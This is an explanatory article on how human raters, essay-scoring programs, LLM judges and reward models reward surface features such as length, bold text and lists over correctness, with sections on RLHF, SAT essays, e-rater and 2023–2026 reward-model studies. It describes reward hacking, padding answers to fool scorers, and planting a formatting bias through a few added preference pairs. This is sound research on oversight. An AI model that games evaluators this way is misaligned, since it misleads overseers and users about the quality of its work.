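# Oversight judgments that follow surface features instead of correctness

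## How verdicts on AI work are collected and what makes them predictable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers, essays and computer code. Developers can check some of this work automatically, for example by running tests on code. For much of the rest, they rely on raters, who may be paid workers, members of the public or other AI models. A rater's verdict is usually simple, such as a choice between two answers to the same question. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, approve work and train new models. Training probably has the largest consequences, because a model trained on these verdicts can learn the mistakes that raters make regularly.

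Some of these mistakes follow surface features, which are properties of a piece of work that anyone can measure without knowing whether the work is correct, such as its length, bullet points or confident wording. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the main training method, lists wordiness, formatting habits and the opening words of an answer among the known biases in human choices. Where such a bias is strong, a surface-only predictor, a simple model given only the surface features, can guess many of the verdicts. But it can also guess many of them when the verdicts are correct, because good answers may tend to be longer than bad ones.

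### From a choice to a training signal

The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They record which of two answers a rater chose and use this preference data to build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Then they train the first model, now called the policy, to write answers that score well.

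Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI collected verdicts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. A reward model of this kind therefore predicts a human rater's choices about as well as another human rater would. This agreement doesn't show that the choices are correct, since two raters who both judge by length will also agree with each other.

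Verdicts also depend on the instructions raters receive. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Lambert notes that in preference data generally, the chosen answer is only the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

To turn choices into scores, developers need a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which originated, as Sun and Shen note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), in the matching of players in games. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that answer A beats answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

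$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. This penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer was two points ahead and about 2.13 if it was two points behind, in which case the fitting procedure pushes its score up.

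The formula has no term for correctness. If raters pick the longer answer more often than not, scoring longer answers higher makes the recorded choices more probable, so the fitted model will score them higher whether the length helped the reader or misled the rater.

The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that only score differences matter. Transitivity can fail when, for example, a rater chooses A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its clarity and C over A for its length. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Sun and Shen point out that a reward model can still be useful, since it only has to rank answers correctly.

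Best-of-*n* selection is the simplest use of a reward model in which only the order of the scores matters. The policy writes *n* answers to one question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged. In RLHF, the policy also writes answers for the reward model to score, but an algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, over thousands of rounds or more. Both procedures search for high scores, and an answer can earn one by being good or by triggering an error in the reward model. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the rater's errors instead of doing the task better. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it with a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. The penalty limits how far the search can go but does not correct the scores.

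Human verdicts are expensive, so many developers now get verdicts from a language model instead. This model, called an LLM judge, receives written instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a grade or a choice. Its verdicts can rank models in a public test or replace human choices as preference data. Lambert reports that these judges tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on tests of reward models.

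### Predictable verdicts, predictable errors and reliance

People often call a rater "biased towards length" without saying which of several things they mean. Suppose, for example, that a rater compares 200 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. The correct answer is longer in 120 pairs and shorter in 80.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Rater picks the correct answer | Rater picks the longer answer |
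|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Correct answer is shorter | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| All pairs | 200 | 148 | 148 |

The rater is right in 148 of 200 pairs, an accuracy of 74%. The rater also picks the longer answer in 148 pairs, so the rule "the longer one wins" predicts 74% of the verdicts without anyone reading the answers or knowing the subject. This share of predictable verdicts is the predictability of the verdict, and measuring it requires only the answers and the verdicts. The same rule would predict 60% of a perfect rater's verdicts, because the longer answer is correct in 120 pairs, but calculating that figure requires an answer key.

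The predictability of the rater's errors is a separate measure. The rater makes 52 errors, and 40 of them (77%) favour the longer answer. If the errors had fallen evenly over all 200 pairs, only 40% would have favoured the longer answer, because the wrong answer is longer in only 40% of pairs. The rater's error rate is 10% when the correct answer is longer and 50% when it is shorter. Calculating these figures requires knowing which answers are correct, and people lack that knowledge on the tasks where they most need a trustworthy rater.

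Reliance is how much a verdict changes when a surface feature changes and the substance does not. The table cannot show whether the rater picks long answers because they are long. The long wrong answers may instead contain subtler mistakes, or come from harder questions, and the rater would have missed those mistakes at any length. To find out, an experimenter needs counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ only in the chosen feature. Suppose the experimenter takes the 80 pairs in which the wrong answer is longer, trims each wrong answer until it is the shorter one while keeping its mistake, and asks for new verdicts. If the rater now picks the correct answer in 72 of the 80 pairs, the same 90% as in the other group, then length caused the whole difference. If the number stays at 40, length had no effect. Trimming an answer without changing its substance is hard,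 and much of the work of auditing a rater goes into it.

The Bradley-Terry formula can express the same verdicts in points. Suppose an answer gets *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being longer than its rival. When the correct answer is longer, it leads by *a* + *b*, and the rater picks it 90% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points. When the correct answer is shorter, it leads by *a* − *b*, and the rater picks it half the time, which corresponds to no lead. So *a* and *b* are both about 1.1 points. A reward model fitted to this rater's verdicts would reward being longer as much as being correct. If a policy can lengthen its answers more easily than it can make them correct, it can raise its reward through length alone.

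This is why a rater's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can mislead. The 200 pairs are an audit distribution, the fixed set on which someone tests the rater. A policy trained against the rater will produce a different mix of answers, called the policy-induced distribution. Suppose the wrong answer is always the longer one in the new mix, and the rater judges such pairs as it did before. Its accuracy then falls from 74% to 50%, which is chance.

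A reward model has a similar weakness. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if the Bradley-Terry formula cannot reproduce a set of preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers were sampled. A reward model that could register only length would behave much the same way in the example. Fitted to all 200 pairs, it would give the longer answer a lead of about one point. Fitted to the 120 pairs alone, it would give a lead of 2.2 points, and fitted to the 80 pairs alone, it would give no lead. Any single figure for how much a rater cares about length therefore applies only to the set of answers used to measure it.

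### Length as honest evidence

Verdicts that can be predicted from length aren't necessarily wrong. Suppose the longer answer had been correct in 148 of the 200 pairs instead of 120. A perfect rater would then have picked it in those 148 pairs, and "the longer one wins" would have predicted 74% of the verdicts. The 74% is evidence of error only when compared with how often the longer answer is correct. In the original example, the rater picked the longer answer 148 times but it was correct only 120 times, so at least 28 verdicts must be wrong, whatever the rater's reasons.

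Correct and useful answers might run longer for good reason, since showing the steps or covering the exceptions takes more words than stating a bare result. This makes length hard to separate from quality, as the instructions for LLM judges show. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early and much-copied test of chat models. It tells the judge to consider the "level of detail" of each answer and, a few lines later, not to let length influence the evaluation. A judge can hardly follow both instructions fully, because detail adds length.

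Lambert thinks style and substance are intertwined, and that critics who dismissed RLHF as "just style" missed much of its value. He cites Starling Beta, a model from March 2024 that rose ten places in a public ranking after RLHF. Its answers got longer, and in his judgement the extra length helped readers. The evidence for that is a little circular, because the ranking is itself made of human verdicts. In a contrary case he quotes, the developers of Alibaba's first Qwen models reported that training on preference data improved the models' results with human raters but worsened them on benchmarks, which are tests with fixed questions and scoring. He also acknowledges that long answers can feel thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, which could be true whether or not the extra length helps.

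Even a rater who knows that length is an imperfect sign of correctness may be right to use it. If the rater in the example had no other way to tell which answer was correct, picking the longer one would be right 60% of the time, which is better than guessing. People also judge human experts, such as doctors and mechanics, partly by manner, and this is often sensible. But relying on length helps only while correct answers tend to be longer, and a policy trained against the rater has some influence over that.

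### Why systematic error became a research area

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, funds work on this problem. The first topic in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda is "systematic human error". AISI argues that training depends critically on people judging what AI models produce, and that their limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots can put regular errors into the training signal. The model may also know more about the task than the person judging it. In AISI's example, a rater cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the general problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

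AISI assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could know in principle, even if nobody can see it at the time. This is reasonable for code and factual questions, but it fits less well with Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where "error" has no clear meaning and the 200-pair calculation could not be done. AISI also treats surface features as potentially useful. It observes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message without being experts themselves, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models.

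In *AI alignment is a human problem*, institute members Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgement enters at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want, from choosing the training data to overseeing the finished system. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: people's judgements are biased and shift with the context, people disagree about values, they can attend to only so much work, they have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they often lack the expertise to check an answer. Limits on attention and expertise seem the most relevant to surface features, because a rater who lacks the time or ability to check answers must still choose one, and length and tone are visible at a glance.

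Psychologists have studied such shortcuts for decades. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris and several co-authors list context effects (an irrelevant third option shifts a choice), anchoring (an initial number pulls later estimates towards it), and satisficing (people stop looking once they find something good enough). They write that these distortions contaminate the feedback behind commercial AI systems, and that researchers have rarely applied the old findings to judgements of free-form text. These errors matter more if AI systems take over safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that human approval does not indicate correctness on loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, and that an over-optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error.

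Hilton and Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random from systematic human error in its analysis of debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A procedure can overcome random errors by asking for human answers often enough, but repeated asking doesn't correct systematic errors, so the procedure also needs some other way to resist them.

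AISI's agenda includes the question of whether pooling the verdicts of several raters would help. Suppose three raters vote on each of the 200 pairs and err independently. Each has a 90% chance of being right on the 120 pairs where the correct answer is longer, and a 50% chance on the 80 where it is shorter. The majority is then right about 97% of the time on the 120 pairs and still 50% of the time on the 80. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, and adding more raters cannot raise it above 80%. The vote removes most of the errors that favoured the shorter answer but none of those that favoured the longer one, so the share of errors favouring the longer answer rises from 77% to 92%.

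## Essay marking by people, scoring software and language models

Researchers have been predicting teachers' essay marks from surface features since the 1960s. In December 1964 Ellis Page, of the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade, the first system for marking essays by computer. His computer couldn't understand an essay, so he looked for features it could count. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page uses "trin" (from "intrinsic") for a quality that human markers care about, such as apt word choice, and "prox" (from "approximation") for a measurable stand-in, such as the share of uncommon words.

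At least four teachers independently marked 272 essays by American school students. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features of each, including the numbers of words, commas and spelling errors. Page then used multiple regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight so that the weighted sum matches the teachers' marks as closely as possible. The sum correlated 0.71 with the marks, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. On its own, average word length correlated 0.51, the number of commas 0.34 and essay length 0.32. Essay length nevertheless received the largest weight in the sum.

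Page also used weights from 138 essays to mark 138 new ones, which four teachers marked as well. The correlations between pairs of the five markers ranged from 0.44 to 0.61 and did not reveal which marker was the computer. The same 30 features predicted teachers' ratings of creativity (0.71) about as well as their ratings of spelling and other mechanics (0.69), although the programs largely ignored word order.

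Creative students may write differently, so this doesn't show that the teachers were judging creativity by commas and long words. Page wanted to simulate the teachers' judgements, however they arrived at them. He had no answer key, so he could check those judgements only against other teachers' marks.

### Length and the SAT essay

In March 2005 the SAT, an American college entrance test, added a 25-minute essay. Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went through marked samples. In Connecticut Public's interview *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay* (2005), he recalled realising that he could score an essay before reading it. He entered the essays' word counts in a spreadsheet next to their scores.

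*SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reports Perelman's finding that marks rose almost in step with length in all 54 marked samples that the College Board, the test's owner, had made public. Essays of about 100 words got the lowest mark, 1, and essays of about 400 words got the highest, 6. Perelman said that anyone marking by length alone would "be right over 90 percent of the time". When Winerip held up an essay too far away for Perelman to read, Perelman guessed its mark correctly.

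The markers' working conditions may have encouraged this. They read each essay once, in two to three minutes, and their guide told them not to penalise factual errors. Perelman's Los Angeles Times article *New SAT* describes an essay that received a perfect 6 even though it gave the wrong year for the attack on Fort Sumter, which opened the American Civil War, and said that two shots were fired instead of 4,000.

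But the 54 samples were few and not randomly selected. The College Board had published them as examples of each mark, so borderline and unusual essays were probably rare. In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a study for the College Board, Kobrin, Deng and Shaw analyzed 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. The correlation between length and marks was 0.62 overall and ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across the six essay questions. Earlier studies had found correlations averaging in the 0.60s.

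A correlation of 0.62 means that length accounts for 39% of the variance in the marks. The two markers' combined scores, which can range from 2 to 12, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so someone who gave every essay the average mark would typically be off by about that much. Guessing from the word count would reduce the typical error only to about 1.4 points. The average essay had 290 words, but one of 220 words earned 11 points out of 12. Length was a good predictor of marks, but a much weaker one than in Perelman's samples, where it predicted them almost perfectly.

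Kobrin and colleagues also recorded whether each handwritten essay reached the second page. Those that did averaged 7.4 points, against 5.3 for the rest. Adjusting for word count narrowed the gap to 7.2 against 6.5. Large handwriting can carry an essay onto a second page without adding content, so the remaining gap is perhaps better evidence than the word count that markers responded to how an essay looked. It could also come partly from counting errors. Two people counting the same essay differed by more than 50 words about 6% of the time, and reaching the second page may have reflected some of the length that the counts missed.

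### Whether the words themselves earn the marks

Kobrin and colleagues defend the marks by arguing that markers are supposed to reward writers for developing a point of view, which takes a certain length. Skilled writers may also write more in 25 minutes, in which case length and marks would correlate even if no marker cared about length. If skill correlates 0.8 with both length and marks, and nothing else connects length to marks, the two will correlate 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), slightly more than the College Board found. Markers who gave extra credit for every additional line could produce the same correlation.

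Padding an essay raises its mark if markers reward length itself, but not if longer essays score higher only because good writers write more. Perelman told Winerip that he would advise students to write as long as possible and include many facts, "even if they're made up". The College Board's correlation cannot show whether that advice would work.

An experiment with counterfactual pairs could test whether length itself affects marks. Kobrin and colleagues suggest writing essays on the same topic, with the same examples, that differ only in length, and giving them to markers in the usual way.

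Some indirect evidence comes from comparing essays written under different time limits. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* compares College Board data with essays he collected at his own university. Length accounts for 40–60% of the variance in marks when students have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. He also cites a study of untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, in which length accounted for 1.7% of the variance.

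The decline fits the idea that length is a proxy for skill. Fluent writers have a large advantage when everyone must write quickly about an unfamiliar subject, but given three days, almost anyone can fill the pages. If markers were simply rewarding length, more time should not have weakened the link between length and scores so much. However, the students, tasks and markers also differed, which makes the comparison less reliable. Longer assignments also usually have a word limit, as Perelman points out, and when all the essays are about the same length, length can't predict much about scores, whatever the markers value.

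### How e-rater used length

Researchers can look directly at what scoring software rewards. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, has used the program e-rater to mark essays since 1999. Burstein and Chodorow report in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* that e-rater agreed with human readers about 92% of the time, as often as the readers agreed with each other.

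High agreement between a scoring program and human readers means little until someone has compared it with the agreement that essay length alone achieves. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) explain that a system that considers only length agrees with human readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other, but is clearly "not valid".

*Beyond Essay Length* (Chodorow and Burstein, 2004), a study for ETS, tested how much of the variation in human marks two versions of the e-rater scoring software could explain beyond what essay length explained. It used essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. An early version, e-rater99, added little to what length explained. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better and depended less on length because it made more use of an essay's topical content and the range and complexity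 of its vocabulary. The agreement rate alone would not have shown that the early version's agreement with human readers came mostly from length.

Removing length from a scoring formula turned out to be difficult. Attali and Burstein tried to make the features of the 2006 version relatively independent of length. For example, because long essays contain more errors, they divided the number of errors by the number of words, after adding one to every error count for statistical reasons. An error-free essay of 200 words therefore has an error rate of 1 in 200, while an error-free essay of 400 words has a rate of 1 in 400 and looks better.

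Two other features reward length more directly, though neither is named for it. The "organization" feature compares the parts of an essay, such as its thesis, main points and conclusion, with a standard five-paragraph pattern. The "development" feature is the average length of those parts. Multiplying the number of parts by their average length gives roughly the length of the essay, so an essay that scores well on both features is usually long. Perelman cites later work in which ETS researchers found that a word count could replace both features.

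A program like this gives the same credit for extra words whether they come from a skilled writer or from padding. In 2001 ETS asked experts to write essays that would trick e-rater, and Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that repeating the same paragraphs was enough to trick it. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in *Stumping e-rater*, report that ETS added flags to later versions as a result.

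Cahill and colleagues used the Babel program to generate 106,239 essays of grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words, and ETS's e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. ETS replies that students are unlikely to write such essays in an exam, and that in high-stakes tests a human expert takes over when e-rater's mark is far from a human reader's. The researchers built a detector that separated nonsense from real work without error in a test on 41,260 essays. It flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 real exam essays, and human readers had given nearly all of those the lowest mark or declared them unscorable.

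The researchers explain that the nonsense essays got high marks because e-rater used the value of each feature without checking whether it was unlike anything in a real essay. On some features, such as the rarity of the words, the nonsense essays hardly overlapped with real ones. The detector caught this trick, but the researchers acknowledge that developers usually block a trick after someone has found it.

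### Language models as markers

An LLM judge has no formula listing the features it scores, so researchers have to infer its reliance on length from its marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared models with human markers on three public collections of essays. The largest, ASAP 2.0, holds 24,728 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with a human mark from 1 to 6. The human marks had a correlation of 0.71 with essay length, compared with 0.47 for the marks from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta and the best of the five tested.

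Kucia and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the model is less swayed by wordiness than people are and keeps more strictly to the marking criteria. The model's agreement with the human marks was at best 0.60, where 1 is perfect. If that figure is treated as a correlation, and the model's disagreements with the human markers had nothing to do with length, its marks would correlate with length at about 0.43 (0.60 × the human marks' 0.71). This is close to the 0.47 they found. The model's marks may therefore have the same link with length as the human marks, weakened by the model's own errors.

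The other two collections contain essays by learners of English. The model's marks correlated with length about as strongly as the human marks did on DREsS (0.39 against 0.37), and more strongly on ELLIPSE (0.33 against 0.18). The model agreed with people less on these collections than on ASAP 2.0. If its errors were unrelated to length, its correlations should have been well below the human ones. The model's marks on these essays therefore seem to follow length, or something that goes with length, in a way that human marks don't.

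People may also have trouble guessing where a model will go wrong. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers. The models' performance had no detectable relation to how hard human experts found a question to mark, and some of the easiest questions for people were the hardest for models. Hardy also gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, changing only the description of its writer from "White" to "Black", and the mark fell from 1 to 0 out of 2. Keeping the essay the same is the right method, but one pair of replies can't establish a pattern, because a model may give the same essay different marks on different occasions.

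Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, used this method on a larger scale. They took 545 short answers from a test of how students would handle difficult situations, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. Their scoring system uses language models to look for relevant behaviour in an answer and a regression formula to turn the findings into a mark from 1 to 5. They added different kinds of text to every answer and had the system mark it again.

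| Version of the answer | Average words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Sentence restating the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66 | 3.28 |

Repeating the answer lowered the mark. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which repetition raised another automated scorer's marks by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. But repetition is a fault in its own right, so a penalty for it could hide a small reward for length. Restating the situation is a better test of whether length is rewarded, because it made the answers 77% longer without adding anything to them, and the average mark hardly changed. The stock sentence raised marks slightly, but it isn't quite empty, since promising to be respectful is arguably part of a good answer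 to such a question.

Spelling also had little effect on the system's marks, which barely changed until random edits had altered more than 30% of the characters. By that point a person can hardly read the text. The designers wanted the system to ignore writing quality, so these results are encouraging. But both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and results for answers of about 54 words may not hold for full essays.

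A language model told to ignore style may still mark answers down for it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They tried to keep the content the same in all 180 rewrites. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta and Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba, marked the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language.

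Both models still marked essays down for how they were written. Informal language lowered scores by an average of 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. Non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90 points, and grammar errors by 0.60 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, the rewriting made little difference. Only one of the twelve comparisons was statistically significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics with Qwen. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models could recognise a correct solution however the student had worded it, whereas an essay requires an overall judgement of quality.

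That explanation is plausible, but the rewriting is hardest to trust for the essays, because slang can make an argument vaguer or weaker, whereas it leaves the solution of an equation intact. A lower mark might therefore be partly deserved. The researchers also wrote all the answers themselves. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

The original answers were also all good, so the experiment measures how much rough wording lowers the score of a good answer. It does not test how much polished wording raises the score of a bad one. The second question is probably more important for judging the work of AI systems, because language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

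## Length and formatting in reward models

Reward models learn from raters' choices much as Page's program learned from teachers' marks. Page picked the features his program counted, but a reward model is a language model that learns to rely on whatever in the text helps it predict the choices, without anyone selecting those features. When a policy is then trained to maximize the reward model's score, a feature that earns even a small bonus can end up in most of the policy's answers.

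### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the longer answers that RLHF produces to the reward models. Early users of RLHF had noticed the increase in length but mostly blamed the training algorithm. The study used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, which are weak by today's standards, so its figures are outdated, but its method for separating length from other factors is still useful.

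The study used three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and the one written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" was labeled worse without anyone comparing the two.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
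|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted by "the longer one wins" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Choices predicted by the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same question | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
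| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward from RLHF came from longer answers. They grouped the answers by length, with each group 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one), and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 points among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

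The WebGPT figure rests on few comparisons because training more than doubled the length of the answers, leaving little overlap in length between old and new ones. When the researchers kept the policy closer to its starting point, the same-length share rose to 15%, which is still small. The share is higher on Stack partly because those answers were already near the maximum length, so the policy had little room to lengthen them.

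This split can't show that the longer answers were no better, since the reward model may have been right to reward them. So the researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing but length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1 \right|$$

The length-only reward depends on how close an answer is to a target length *L*, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. OpenAI models, prompted to choose as human raters would, compared each trained policy with the starting model. The policies trained on length alone beat the starting model almost exactly as often as those trained on a real reward model.

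Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these simulated raters may favour length themselves, but length alone didn't determine their judgments. When the WebGPT starting model wrote eight answers to each question and the researchers kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training had changed more than length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetition, so the policy gained length by being more descriptive. The result still calls into question the value of the reward models, since training them on tens of thousands of comparisons achieved little more than rewarding length alone.

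Choosing the longer answer predicted only 56% of the human preferences in the WebGPT data, yet length correlated at 0.72 with the reward. To find out why, the researchers tracked how confidently the reward model judged each training pair. On most pairs it hardly favoured either answer. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer one, including on most of the pairs it got confidently wrong. Length is a weak predictor of what raters want, but it is easy to detect, and it can dominate the scores of a model that has learned little else.

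### From the data to the model

Formatting can also influence preference models. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that contained bold text, lists, emojis or links, made a copy of each without that feature, and had seven preference models compare the two versions. Six of the seven chose the version with bold text more than 75% of the time. The rates varied more for emojis (15% to 97%) and links (27% to 87%). Bold type adds no information, but a link can lead the reader to a source, so favouring links isn't clearly a mistake.

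These preferences often follow small imbalances in the training data. One of the models, FsfairX, was trained on 700,000 comparisons in which bold text appeared in 2.4% of the chosen answers and 1.7% of the rejected ones. It chose the bold version 95.5% of the time. Emojis were slightly rarer in the chosen answers (0.5%, compared with 0.6% of the rejected ones), and it chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time.

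Zhang and colleagues then created such a bias on purpose. They deleted every example with the formatting feature from a large preference dataset and added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected answer was otherwise identical. The percentages below show how often the resulting reward model chose the formatted version.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
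|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The collection held 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few were probably enough because, when two answers differ only in bold type, the reward model can match the recorded choice only by scoring bold type higher. The researchers had also deleted every example that would have counteracted this. In ordinary data, bold text appears in both preferred and rejected answers, and the answers differ in many other ways, so 500 ordinary pairs would probably have less effect.

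The bias also passed from the reward models to the policies trained with them. Zhang and colleagues started from a Llama 3 chat model that already used a lot of bold text and lists. After training, it used more of both, even when the reward model was trained on the data without any added pairs. The increase was larger when the reward model scored fresh answers from the current policy throughout training than when it scored one fixed batch at the start. With fresh answers, each round of training can build on the formatting that the previous round encouraged.

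Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' judgments with people's on the same counterfactual pairs. They studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, a language model rewrote about 100 answers to exaggerate it. Rewriting also changes other things, such as the text's general polish, so the model then rewrote each exaggerated version back to normal, and the researchers compared the two rewrites rather than comparing against the original. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

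The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. This figure may be somewhat too high because people could declare a tie, and the measure counts anything short of a majority for the exaggerated version as a preference for the normal one.

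To see where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the four reward models in their study. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

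The jump from 65.5% to 89.5% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. If a reward model has learned exactly that bonus for structure, it will score the structured answer 0.64 points higher when two answers differ only in structure, and so choose it in 100% of such pairs. A high win rate on counterfactual pairs therefore shows that a bonus is consistent, but not that it is large. The same applies to FsfairX and bold text.

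Comparing the reward models with people is more informative, and the results differ by feature. For structure, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists nearly as much. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half. So the models seem to have accurately learned the human preference for lists, which may or may not favor better answers, but people mostly don't share the models' preference for jargon and vagueness.

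### Strong reward models in 2026

Developers have since curated their preference data to remove the reward for length, with some success. *PIKA* (2025), a study of synthetic training data, used a reward model to score five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so length still mattered, but much less than in 2023.

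*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa, from 2023. One of the five then led RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words and a wrong one of about 184, then padded the correct one to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

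| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when the two were about equally long, so its 83.7% score comes from length. The four newer models have the opposite fault, and were more likely to choose a wrong solution when the correct one was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell almost to chance. These drops would be partly justified if the small Llama model introduced new mistakes while padding. But the correction in the last column removes most of the drop in three of the four models, which suggests that length was the main cause.

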